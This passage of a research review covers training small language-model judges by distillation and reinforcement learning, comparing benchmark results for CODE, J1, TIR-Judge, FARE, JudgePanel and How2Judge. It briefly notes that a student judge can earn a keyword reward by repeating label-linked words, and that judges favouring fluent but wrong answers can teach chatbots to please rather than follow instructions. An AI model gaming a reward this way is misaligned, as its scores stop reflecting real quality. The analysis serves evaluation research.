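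### CODE: explaining labels that people had already given

Pit (2025), in *Henry at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, instead gave the teachers the label. The shared task was a competition to build judges of AI mathematics tutors. Pit's system, CODE, had to decide whether a tutor's reply gives the pupil useful guidance, using the labels "yes", "to some extent" and "no".

Pit started with 3,589 labelled replies. GPT-4o and a Claude Sonnet model each received the conversation, the reply and the human label, and wrote a justification. They worked in batches of ten because larger batches led to vague or invented explanations. Pit then selected justifications by hand, favouring specific and varied ones.

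The student was Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model from Microsoft. Its training had three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The student learned to write the justification from the conversation and reply, without the label.
2. Reinforcement learning. It earned rewards for using the justification's key words, for a positive or negative tone that fitted the label, and for text that the untrained model found probable.
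3. Classification. Pit froze the student and trained a small classifier to predict the label from the justification that the student had written.

A student can earn the first reward by repeating words that tend to go with a label, even if those words don't describe the reply. The third reward discourages strings of unconnected keywords, but it doesn't discourage a fluent justification of the wrong verdict.

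| Judge | Validation accuracy | Validation F1 | Test accuracy | Test F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 56% | 58% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70% | 61% | – | – |
| CODE | 74% | 64% | 63% | 53% |

CODE came tenth in the competition. When Pit merged "yes" and "to some extent" into one label, its test accuracy rose to 78%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in the middle category.

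Pit attributes CODE's lead partly to the quality of the justifications, but the comparison doesn't establish this. CODE was trained on thousands of labels from this task, while the larger models were only prompted. A Phi model trained on the labels alone might have done as well, but Pit didn't test one.

Another team in the competition, Roh and Bang (2025), did include such a baseline. In *bea-jh at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, they trained GLM-4-9B, a larger open model, in two ways. One version learned to output only the label. The other wrote its reasoning first and was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct labels and no explanations from a teacher. The table gives F1 on their evaluation set for the competition's four questions.

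| Question about the tutor's reply | Labels only | Reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it recognise the mistake? | 0.715 | 0.564 |
| Does it say where the mistake is? | 0.481 | 0.569 |
| Does it give useful guidance? | 0.593 | 0.571 |
| Is it clear what to do next? | 0.542 | 0.664 |

Reasoning helped on two questions, hurt badly on one and made little difference to guidance, the question CODE was built for. On the official guidance test, Roh and Bang's reasoning model had an accuracy of 67% and an F1 of 0.55, slightly better than CODE. Its larger base model may explain the difference, but the result shows that a judge can be competitive without GPT-4o's justifications.

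### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Roh and Bang used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the same method that Pit used in CODE's second stage. The student judges an item several times, and training makes the judgments that earned more than the group's average more likely. If R is a judgment's reward, its weight in training is

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose six of eight judgments are correct and earn 1, and the other two earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct judgment a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one a weight of −1.73. If the judgments are all correct or all wrong, the student learns nothing from the item. This method needs only the correct verdict, and the student develops its own reasoning to reach it.

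Correct verdicts are easy to obtain for mathematics but not for open-ended chat. The Self-Taught Evaluator (2024) addresses this by creating pairs of answers where the better one is known in advance. A model answers both the original instruction and a slightly altered version of it, and the second answer should be worse for the original instruction. The evaluator then judges these pairs and uses rejection sampling to train on its own judgments that reached the right verdict, without a stronger teacher.

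Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of data with GRPO in *J1*. They made 17,000 pairs from real chatbot requests and 5,000 from mathematics problems, in which the worse answer had a wrong result. The chat pairs, like Prometheus's made-to-order answers, may be easier to judge than natural ones. The main version of J1 received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

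The comparison with EvalPlanner comes close to isolating the training method, because that earlier judge was trained by DPO on the same pairs. The table also includes Llama models that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 reasoning chains from R1, its large reasoning model. JudgeBench counts a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the right response whichever one comes first.

| Training | 8B, RewardBench | 8B, JudgeBench | 70B, RewardBench | 70B, JudgeBench |
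| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No judge training | 69.5% | 32.3% | 85.4% | 48.6% |
| R1's reasoning chains | 73.7% | 30.5% | 86.9% | 46.0% |
| EvalPlanner (DPO) | 83.0% | 30.2% | 93.8% | 56.6% |
| J1 (GRPO) | 85.7% | 42.0% | 93.3% | 60.0% |

Reinforcement learning was clearly better than DPO for the small model on JudgeBench. The advantage was smaller at 70B, and it disappeared on RewardBench. The R1 row provides little evidence about distilling a judge, because R1's chains were general reasoning and not judgments. But it does suggest that learning to write long chains of thought isn't enough to make a student a good judge.

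J1 still had position bias. The 8B version reversed 36.8% of its verdicts on one large benchmark when the answers were swapped. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders reduced this to 28.7%. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version on the same pairs, rewarding it when the better answer got the higher score. This version scores each answer separately, so it can't have position bias. It gave both answers the same score on only 9.4% of pairs.

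JudgeLRM and RM-R1, also from 2025, are judges trained with reinforcement learning, though RM-R1 first trains on judgments distilled from a teacher. In Liu and Wang's tests, JudgeLRM-7B averaged 47.2%, the 7B versions of RM-R1 53.9% and 57.3%, and the best 32B version 65.6%. ReVeR scored 68.1% with 4 billion parameters, but distillation may not explain all of its lead, because its base model is newer and scored 57.0% without further training, and ReVeR can run programs, which the others can't.

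### Does the teacher's reasoning help?

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two versions of TIR-Judge, which can also run Python, on the same 26,000 pairs with known verdicts. The first version was trained to copy about 10,000 judgments from Gemini 2.5 Flash, filtered by rejection sampling, and then went through reinforcement learning. The second, which had no teacher, started with reinforcement learning and then alternated between fine-tuning on its own correct judgments and more reinforcement learning.

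The table gives the average pairwise accuracy over the six benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used for pairs.

| Judge | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, no judge training | 63.7% | 70.0% |
| TIR-Judge, with teacher's judgments | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| TIR-Judge, without teacher | 76.4% | 76.5% |

On average, the teacher's reasoning made no real difference at 8B, and the 4B student did slightly better without it. The teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 76.4% with the same kind of tool, so the students had little left to learn from it. A stronger teacher might have helped more. The results also varied by task. Students trained with the teacher scored higher on IFBench, which tests whether answers follow instructions, by 3.4 points at 4B and 5.4 at 8B, but lower on a set of mostly mathematical and factual tests, by 5.0 and 2.7 points.

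Reinforcement learning seems to matter more than the source of the rationales. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning the student on its own filtered judgments brought only modest gains until they added reinforcement learning. Giving the untrained models a Python interpreter didn't help, and on IFBench it lowered the 8B model's accuracy from 61.3% to 52.5%.

For developers who already have thousands of reliable verdicts, the best available evidence favours reinforcement learning, optionally after training on a teacher's rationales. But no study here compares pure distillation with pure reinforcement learning on the same model and data. Distillation is simpler to run, and it worked well for ReVeR's judge without any reinforcement learning, although one attempt to copy an exam-question judge through its reasoning chains failed. Developers without labels still need the teacher, but perhaps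 only to supply verdicts for the reward, as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### What longer reasoning costs

J1's pairwise judgments settled at around 500 tokens during training, and its pointwise ones at 300 to 400. ReVeR learned from much longer teacher outputs, with a median of 2,000 tokens for a rubric and 3,100 for a judgment. Comparing two answers takes one rubric and two judgments, so ReVeR would write about 8,200 tokens per comparison if its outputs are as long as its teacher's.

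Suppose a small model costs 5 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens, and each pair takes a 1,500-token prompt. A million five-token verdicts then cost $76, of which $75 is for input. With 500 tokens of reasoning each, they cost $175. With 8,200 tokens each, the output alone costs $1,640, more than twenty times the total for the bare verdicts. ReVeR costs less per answer when many answers share a rubric, but even when sixteen answers share one, it writes about 3,200 tokens for each.

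Repeating each judgment multiplies the cost again, and the gains vary widely. Averaging five judgments per answer raised ReVeR's accuracy from 68.1% to 73.5%, above that of a single judgment from its teacher. J1's 8B version gained only 1.5 points, from 59.8% to 61.3%, from a majority vote over 32 judgments.

Developers can also train a student to be brief. When several of TIR-Judge's own judgments on an item were correct, Xu and colleagues kept only one for fine-tuning, preferring the shortest or the one that ran the fewest programs. They credit this selection with making the finished judge faster than text-only judges, even though it also had to execute code.

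## Tests outside the training data: other formats, new questions, newer models

Most scores in the earlier sections come from items that resemble the student's training data. Developers who use a distilled judge soon go beyond that data. They ask for scores from a student trained to choose between two answers, add new questions, and judge generators that didn't exist when they trained the student. Huang and colleagues tested the change of format in 2024, and Singh and colleagues tested new questions and stronger generators in 2026.

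### Four judges on each other's tests

Huang and colleagues ran the released versions of JudgeLM, PandaLM, Prometheus and Auto-J on all four test sets. Auto-J is a 13B judge from 2023, built on Llama 2 and trained on collections of human preferences. It handles both pairwise and pointwise judging, while JudgeLM and PandaLM learned only pairwise judging and Prometheus only pointwise. The researchers changed the prompts only as much as the new format required.

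The first three columns of the table give the share of pairs on which the judge matched the label. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's scores and the intended scores, on rubrics that were used to train Prometheus.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.39% | 68.17% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.44% | 68.97% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
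| Auto-J-13B | 77.79% | 72.17% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.58% | 29.03% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer separately | 54.24% | 45.25% | 47.8% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.57% | 64.36% | 42.7% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.24% | 75.78% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

Prometheus scored 0.864 on its own test, ahead of GPT-4's 0.742, but when it had to choose between two answers, it did worse than random guessing among three verdicts. Having it score each answer separately and then comparing the scores raised its result on JudgeLM's test to 54.24%, still 18 points behind GPT-3.5. Ties probably explain some of the remaining gap, since two answers of different quality can easily get the same score on a five-point scale. The pairwise judges also did poorly outside their usual format. When scoring single answers, their correlations were around 0.40, well below GPT-3.5's 0.636.

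Judges' performance often fell much less when the test set changed but the format did not. JudgeLM matched PandaLM's human labels almost as often as PandaLM did, and Auto-J, which was trained on neither data set, beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test. Auto-J also came close to GPT-3.5 on Prometheus's test. Auto-J is larger than the two pairwise judges, so its training on both formats may not fully explain its results, but the table suggests that the format was the main obstacle.

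All four judges had trained on single questions and answers, so conversations with more than one turn were also unfamiliar. On MT-Bench, whose conversations have two turns, the judges scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, while GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

### Polished wrong answers

Huang and colleagues also used LLMBar, a 2023 test by Zeng and colleagues that measures whether good writing misleads a judge. One of its five sets contains ordinary pairs of answers. In the other four, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better, perhaps because it is longer or more fluent. If the instruction asks for a one-sentence summary, the wrong answer might be an elegant essay.

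| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Neighbor set | Other three sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0% | 23.1% | 26.1–46.8% |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.0% | 16.5% | 21.7–42.6% |
| Auto-J-13B | 70.0% | 20.9% | 21.7–46.8% |
| Prometheus-7B | 53.0% | 22.4% | 17.4–32.6% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 62.0% | 26.9% | 34.8–55.3% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 64.2% | 75.0–76.6% |

The four students scored below the 50% expected from random guessing because they mostly chose the polished wrong answer. Using such a judge as a reward for training a chatbot could do real damage, because the chatbot would learn to write well instead of following instructions.

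Huang and colleagues' small DeBERTa classifier beat all four students on each of the difficult sets. The researchers suggest that the bias comes from language modelling itself, since a model trained to write fluent text may also rate it higher. GPT-4 is also a language model but was far less affected, so this can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues didn't run the base models on LLMBar before judge training, so their results can't show whether that training caused the bias or only failed to remove it.

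### New criteria and new prompts

A general judge should also be able to apply a single criterion, such as whether an answer contains made-up facts. Huang and colleagues tested this on HaluEval by comparing a prompt about factual accuracy with each judge's usual prompt. On question answering, Auto-J was right 58.3% of the time with the specific prompt and 59.6% with the usual one. Prometheus scored 47.9% and 48.9%, and GPT-4 scored 72.5%. The researchers conclude that the student models had lost the ability to understand instructions.

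HaluEval is a weak test of that claim, because a model that doesn't know the facts can't find the errors however well it understands the prompt. On the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench, by contrast, the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.77% to 86.88%. This gain of 15 points shows that at least one of the students could still respond to a new criterion, although Huang and colleagues describe Auto-J's performance as roughly the same with either prompt.

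They also tried two common ways of improving a prompt. Asking for reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 64.36% to 69.97% and GPT-4's from 75.78% to 77.08%. JudgeLM and PandaLM gained nothing, because they kept writing in the format they had learned. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on the same test from 68.17% to 41.14%, but it also cut GPT-4's to 64.86%, so this result is weaker evidence about distilled judges in particular.

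### Are these judges only classifiers?

Huang and colleagues argue that training on one task with one prompt turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. On this view, the student learns which features of a text go with which label in one data set and stops evaluating answers in any general sense, so what it learns is of little use elsewhere.

Their evidence comes from training three kinds of model on each judge's data: a 7B Vicuna that writes its verdict, the same Vicuna with a classification layer, and the much smaller DeBERTa. DeBERTa nearly matched the released JudgeLM. It scored 72.27% on PandaLM's test, higher than the released PandaLM, and reached a correlation of 0.835 on Prometheus's test, against 0.864 for Prometheus. It did much worse only on Auto-J's test, with 31.7% against 53.6%, possibly because many of those items are longer than the 512 tokens it can read.

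These scores don't show that the large students solve the tests the way DeBERTa does, because two models can get the same score using different methods.

The researchers therefore compared the models' predictions too. On JudgeLM's test, the three models agreed with each other at an F1 of 83 to 85, but with GPT-4 at only 64 to 65. (F1 here gives rare verdicts such as ties more weight than accuracy does.) Part of the gap arises because this GPT-4 is a later version than the one that labelled JudgeLM's data, and its own F1 against those labels is 72.8. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would therefore score only 72.8 against the later version, about eight points above the three models.

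On Prometheus's test, the three models correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.98, while GPT-4 correlated at 0.74 with the intended scores and only about 0.63 with the models. Random errors in the training labels wouldn't explain this pattern. Models that learned to ignore such errors would agree with each other more than with the labels, but GPT-4 would also agree with the models at least as well as with the labels, because removing random noise from one set of scores raises its correlation with any other judge's. The models must have shared mistakes that GPT-4 didn't make, and this is the best evidence for the classifier argument.

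The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the models degenerated, which would mean they were better general judges before training. Huang and colleagues compare the students with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but not with the students' base models, which weren't good judges. Before training, Vicuna-13B usually failed even to produce a pair of scores.

Later studies that do include the base model give a more favourable picture of training, with exceptions:

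- In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a score for inconsistent verdicts fell from 0.530 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.245 for M-Prometheus-3B, a multilingual judge trained from it.
- *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on the preferences of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Their agreement with this teacher rose significantly, though on test items from the same mixture as the training data.
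- *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested two sizes of the Latxa model on FLASK after training them on other feedback data. Training improved the 8B model on this unfamiliar test but made the 70B model worse, possibly by making it overconfident.

The base model's ability may explain the last result. A weak model has little general judging ability to lose, but a strong one can get worse when it is trained on a narrow data set.

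The training method may also matter. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judges of images and text on a benchmark that posed familiar tasks in a new input format. The judge trained by supervised fine-tuning performed much worse in the new format, even though it had learned several tasks, while the one trained by reinforcement learning did not.

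### Judging stronger generators

Singh and colleagues' study, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, asks how long a trained judge stays useful. It separates two things that can change after training. A pairwise judge's input consists of a question and two answers, so its distribution can be written as

X = Q × R × R

where Q is the distribution of questions and R the distribution of answers. A new benchmark changes Q, and a new generator changes R.

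Singh and colleagues used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Every question has a known answer, so the correct verdict is objective. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, four models were right in 17% to 26% of attempts and the other five in 42% to 50%. The researchers call these groups weak and strong and treat them as stand-ins for older and newer models. The groups don't match age exactly, since the weak Ministral-8B came out a month after the strong Qwen2.5-7B.

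Each test or training pair contained one right and one wrong answer by the same generator, so a student couldn't learn that answers in a certain model's style are usually right. The teacher, GPT-4o, judged every training pair several times, and the researchers kept the pairs it had judged both correctly and incorrectly. They trained students from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B with SFT, DPO or both. The weak and strong training sets each had 70,000 DeepScaleR examples and covered the same questions. A pair counted as correct only if the student chose the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

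Let A(w, s) be the accuracy of a judge trained on weak generators' answers and tested on strong generators' answers, and so on for the other combinations. The study defines four measures:

- Future-proofing is A(w, s) − A(w, w), the change when an old judge meets stronger generators.
- Refresh advantage is A(s, s) − A(w, s), the gain on strong answers from training on strong answers.
- Backward compatibility is A(s, w) − A(w, w), the change on weak answers when a new judge replaces an old one.
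- Compatibility shift is A(s, w) − A(s, s), the change when a new judge goes back to weaker generators.

Here are the scores for Ministral 8B with DPO, on questions it hadn't seen.

| Training | Tested on weak answers | Tested on strong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.81% | 29.14% |
| Weak answers | 56.41% | 54.86% |
| Strong answers | 57.15% | 59.15% |

The old judge, trained on weak answers, scores 1.6 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones. A new judge trained on strong answers beats the old one by 4.3 points on strong answers and, in this case, by 0.7 points on weak answers. The new judge scores 2.0 points lower on weak answers than on strong ones.

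All nine combinations of student and training method lost accuracy on strong generators' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The untrained models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, and the average loss was about the same with training (3.6 points) as without it (3.5). Singh and colleagues conclude that the trained judges aren't future-proof, but these similar losses suggest that most of the drop comes from harder test items, presumably because a strong model's wrong answers are more convincing.

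The refresh advantage is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same items. It was positive in all nine cases, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points and averaging about 4. Students trained with SFT alone gained at most 2.0 points from newer data, while those trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, gained at least 4.0. Ministral 8B trained with both methods gained the most, although the study's text attributes the largest gain to the 24B model.

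The compatibility shift is the clearest evidence that students adapt to the generators they train on. Weak generators' answers are easier for untrained models to judge, but after training on strong generators' answers, students did worse on the weak ones than on the strong ones in eight of nine cases, by 1.3 to 3.4 points.

Even so, an outdated judge keeps most of the benefit of training. The untrained Mistral 24B scored 38.03% on strong answers. Training it with both methods raised this score to 65.21% when the training data contained weak answers and 71.14% when it contained strong ones, so training on weak answers gave 82% of the gain from training on strong ones. For the two smaller students, the shares were 76% and 87%.

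### Updating a judge

Developers who retrain a judge on new generators may still need it for old ones, for example to keep a leaderboard comparable. Backward compatibility ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 points, with an average loss of about one point. The average gain on strong answers was four times as large, so retraining was worth it in most cases. The main exception is SFT, where all three students lost more on weak answers than they gained on strong ones.

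Continuing to train the old judge on new answers takes less compute than training a new judge from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO, giving the old judge one pass over the data from strong generators, where a new judge gets three. The table shows accuracy on strong generators' answers.

| Student | Old judge | Old judge, updated | New judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.94% | 37.22% | 40.91% |
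| Ministral 8B | 54.86% | 54.84% | 59.15% |
| Mistral 24B | 65.36% | 66.08% | 69.73% |

In these scores, the new judge still leads the updated one by 3.7 to 4.3 points, which contradicts the study's conclusion that updating removes most of the benefit of training a new judge. The plotted values of 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 match the updated judge's gain over the old one, so the researchers seem to have mistaken a small gain for a small remaining gap. Updating also lowered the two Mistral students' accuracy on weak answers by 1.1 and 1.7 points. Longer training might have worked better, but on this evidence developers should train a new judge from the base model if they can afford it.

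### New questions

Singh and colleagues compared the students' accuracy on new questions with their accuracy on fresh answers to training questions, written by the same generators. In 17 of 18 cases on DeepScaleR, the students did worse on the new questions, by 2.1 to 10.2 points. The 24B student trained with DPO on strong answers scored 79.12% on the training questions and 69.73% on the new ones. Without training, the same model scored slightly higher on the new questions, so they weren't harder. The student had evidently memorised something about the training questions, probably their solutions, that helped it check answers it had never seen.

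A judge's higher accuracy on questions it saw in training can be an advantage when a benchmark's questions are fixed. Those questions can be included in the training data, as long as the answers used for testing are new. A judge meant for arbitrary questions needs a test set with none of its training questions, or its measured accuracy will be several points too high. The largest student also had the largest drops in accuracy on new questions, so using a bigger model doesn't solve the problem.

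The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro. Students lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong generators' answers, gained 1.3 to 4.4 from newer training data and lost 1.2 to 4.5 on new questions. MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge and less on long reasoning, but its training sets were also much smaller, at 10,000 pairs each. Neither data set includes open-ended questions like those in MT-Bench, so the size of these effects in ordinary chat is unknown.

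### Broader data and better base models

A natural response to both studies is to train on more formats and more generators. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, which shares three researchers with the shelf-life study, did this with 2.5 million examples covering five tasks: choosing between two answers, scoring one answer, finding a faulty step in a solution, and checking an answer with or without a reference. Twelve generators from six model families wrote the answers for part of the data, a choice the paper justifies with Singh and colleagues' results. The student trains on its own judgments, selected by rejection sampling from four per example.

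FARE-20B, the larger of the two resulting judges, started from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B. The table compares both judges with GPT-5, a leading model when the paper appeared in October 2025.

| Test | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeBench (correctness) | 59.43 | 64.29 | 84.86 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench (correctness) | 50.51 | 57.05 | 79.57 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 87.0 |
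| RM-Bench (subtle errors and style) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| When2Call (use of tools) | 61.33 | 76.67 | 75.78 |
| ProcessBench (faulty steps) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| VerifyBench-Hard (checking against a reference) | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |

Broad training brought FARE-20B level with GPT-5 at two specialised tasks, judging tool use and finding faulty steps. It helped much less on the three tests of picking the correct answer, where GPT-5 still leads by 13 to 23 points. A judge can learn formats from enough examples, but it can't reliably grade problems that are too hard for it.

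Much of the progress since 2023 comes from better base models. Without judge training, gpt-oss-20B beat every specialised judge of up to 32 billion parameters on JudgeBench except FARE-20B. FARE-8B scored 55.71 on JudgeBench, only 3.4 points above the ordinary Qwen3-8B, and scored slightly below it on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench.

Narrow training still causes failures like those seen in 2024. On When2Call, the 14B and 32B versions of RM-R1 scored 19.9 and 23.9, both below the 25 expected from random guessing.

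The best recent result for a small judge comes from *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which distilled a panel of strong models into a 14B student. Three models judged each pair of answers separately and then discussed any disagreement. If they still disagreed, a final judge decided. In one example, the question was how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours, and both answers were 16 hours. One panellist pointed out that shirts dry at the same time, so the correct answer is four hours, and the final verdict was a tie. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human one, trained the student to write out the whole discussion by itself, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

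| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, no judge training | – | 86.24% | 72.25% | – |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 65.81% | 90.45% | 74.50% | 40.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general model | 67.08% | 89.87% | 85.17% | 42.89% |
| JudgePanel | 74.45% | 91.33% | 87.54% | 45.61% |

JudgePanel beat all eight specialised judges in the comparison, including two with 70 billion parameters, on every benchmark. Judge training clearly improved on the base model here, with a gain of 15 points on RM-Bench. Further training on 200 to 500 labelled examples similar to each benchmark's raised JudgePanel's JudgeBench score to 77.93%. This suggests an inexpensive way to prepare a judge for a new field, though it requires running the panel again.

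In the table, DeepSeek-R1-70B, which had no judge training, beat all eight specialised judges on three of the four benchmarks. Qian and colleagues didn't compare JudgePanel with any closed frontier model. JudgePanel scored 67.98% on JudgeBench when a verdict had to be correct in both response orders. GPT-5 scored 84.86% under the same rule in the FARE paper, though the two papers may have used different parts of the benchmark.

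### Specialised judges against ordinary small models

For a developer with a limited budget, an ordinary small model is often the more useful comparison. In March 2026, Biskupski and Kleber tested five specialised models on tasks that included detecting personal information and content that could harm a brand. All five did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B with a simple prompt and no training as a judge. The researchers concluded that specialised models are unsuitable as general judges.

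The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. Four of the five models are safety filters, such as Llama Guard 3, that weren't designed to follow arbitrary criteria. The only judge was the 7B version of Prometheus 2, from 2024. It beat Qwen only on personal information, but it had to give yes-or-no verdicts, a format it wasn't trained on, and it may have lacked the reference answers it depends on. The test had only 534 items, all labelled by one person. The experiment confirms Huang and colleagues' finding that a narrowly trained judge performs badly in a new format, but it doesn't show how FARE or JudgePanel would have done.

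Small general models also judge some subjects better than others. *SLMJury* (2026) tested them as judges and found that the best scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Qwen 2.5 models scored above 90% on mathematics but below 65% on general tasks. A distilled judge's drop on unfamiliar material is therefore not enough to show that distillation caused it, so developers should also test the base model on the same items.

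Cheap general models have also become strong enough to compete with distilled judges. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked judges of multi-turn conversations by Elo, a rating based on the results of many comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 1959, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1867. Google's open Gemma 4 31B scored 1695, ahead of the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 with 1510. Gemma cost $0.0023 per comparison, less than a tenth of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

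## How2Judge: GPT-5 copied for a single task

A student model needs less general ability if it only has to answer one question. Chang and colleagues trained How2Judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, to copy GPT-5's judgments of whether a set of how-to instructions contains a mistake serious enough to make them useless.

### The task and its definition

The researchers had GPT-4.1 extract 351,162 procedures from 980,000 web pages on 14 topics, from cooking to law. They set aside 7,000 of these as a benchmark, How2Bench. Each procedure has a goal, a list of resources and reference steps. The generator receives the goal, the resources and the number of steps, and writes that many one-sentence steps. The judge compares them with the reference steps and lists every critical failure. The generated steps pass only if the list is empty.

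In one example, the goal is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. The reference includes a 30-day wait in which the co-owners can offer to buy the share. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the wait, so its instructions failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 worded and ordered the steps differently but kept the wait, and both passed.

A critical failure can be a missing or unnecessary step, a contradiction, severe vagueness or any other departure from the reference that prevents the reader from reaching the goal. Harmless differences don't count, such as a different gift message when the goal is to make a terracotta pot as a gift.

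People found this line hard to draw. In early pilots with 300 annotations, many annotators either flagged every difference from the reference or overlooked obvious failures because the text read well. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.273. This measure resembles Cohen's kappa but works with any number of annotators:

α = 1 − D / E

D is the observed disagreement and E is the disagreement expected by chance, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

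Chang and colleagues revised the training material several times, and the final version explained five critical failures and six acceptable differences. They also gave annotators a short qualification test and kept the three who did best. Those three labelled 200 sets of instructions with an alpha of 0.593. The rise in alpha therefore reflects better-chosen annotators as well as a clearer definition. The form of the question also mattered, since alpha was only 0.307 when the annotators also had to agree on where the first failure occurred.

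An alpha of 0.593 still leaves a lot of disagreement. The labels were almost evenly split between pass and fail, so expected disagreement (E) is about 0.5 and observed disagreement (D) about 0.2, which means that two annotators disagreed on roughly one item in five. When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so about 30% of the items, or roughly 60 of the 200, must have been split. On those items, one changed vote could have reversed the human verdict.

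### Copying GPT-5

GPT-5 matched the human majority more often than the other four frontier models tested, but grading the whole benchmark with it costs about $15 each time. Chang and colleagues collected about 73,000 GPT-5 annotations to train a student model. The instructions came from 14 generators, ranging from GPT-5 to partly trained 1B versions of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They removed any overlap with the 200 human-labelled items and fine-tuned Qwen3 8B for three epochs (passes over the data), with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 64.

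GPT-5 judged every example twice, and only those that got the same verdict both times were kept. Like PandaLM's filter, this probably removes many borderline cases along with the teacher's random errors, but a mistake that GPT-5 makes both times stays in the data.

### Which errors the student shares with its teacher

On the 200 human-labelled items, GPT-5 matched the human majority on 166 (83.0%). The student matched GPT-5 on 181 (90.5%) and the human majority on 161 (80.5%). Because there are only two possible verdicts, these counts imply that the two models share 27 errors.

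The student and GPT-5 gave different verdicts on 19 items, and on each of them exactly one of the two matched the human majority. Let c be the number of GPT-5's errors that the student corrected and n the number of new errors that it added:

c + n = 200 − 181 = 19

166 + c − n = 161

The second equation gives n − c = 5, so n = 12 and c = 7. GPT-5 made 34 errors, so the student repeated 34 − 7 = 27 of them.

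| | GPT-5 right | GPT-5 wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student right | 154 | 7 | 161 |
| Student wrong | 12 | 27 | 39 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

A developer who compared the student only with GPT-5 would count 19 errors instead of 39, and on 7 of those 19 the student agrees with people. The developer would also miss the 27 errors that the student shares with GPT-5. The student may not have inherited all of these, since some items may be hard for any model and the human majority may be wrong on others.

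With 200 items, the sampling error is large. The 95% confidence interval for the student's agreement with people runs from about 75% to 86%. The student trails GPT-5 by 2.5 points, with a standard error of √(12 + 7 − 5²/200) / 200, or about 2.2 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from a lead of 2 points to a deficit of 7. The student repeats 79% of GPT-5's errors in this sample, with an interval from about 63% to 90%.

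The reported percentages for each label imply that 98 of the 200 items contained a critical failure. GPT-5 missed 16 of these and wrongly failed 18 of the other 102. The student missed 20 and wrongly failed 19. Its kappa with the human majority is therefore about 0.61, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.

Chang and colleagues chose the 200 items to avoid subjects that require specialised knowledge, so the student may do worse on those subjects. One of their examples, a laboratory protocol for copying DNA, suggests that it does. How2Judge failed Gemini's version because it didn't specify the temperatures and times for the machine. But it passed Claude's version, which was just as vague and specified only "appropriate cycling conditions".

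### Checks for self-preference and length

How2Judge ranks its own teacher, GPT-5, first on How2Bench. GPT-5 passes 68.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.1%. To check for self-preference, Chang and colleagues had How2Judge, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 score the same outputs from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. The scores differed, but all four judges produced the same ranking.

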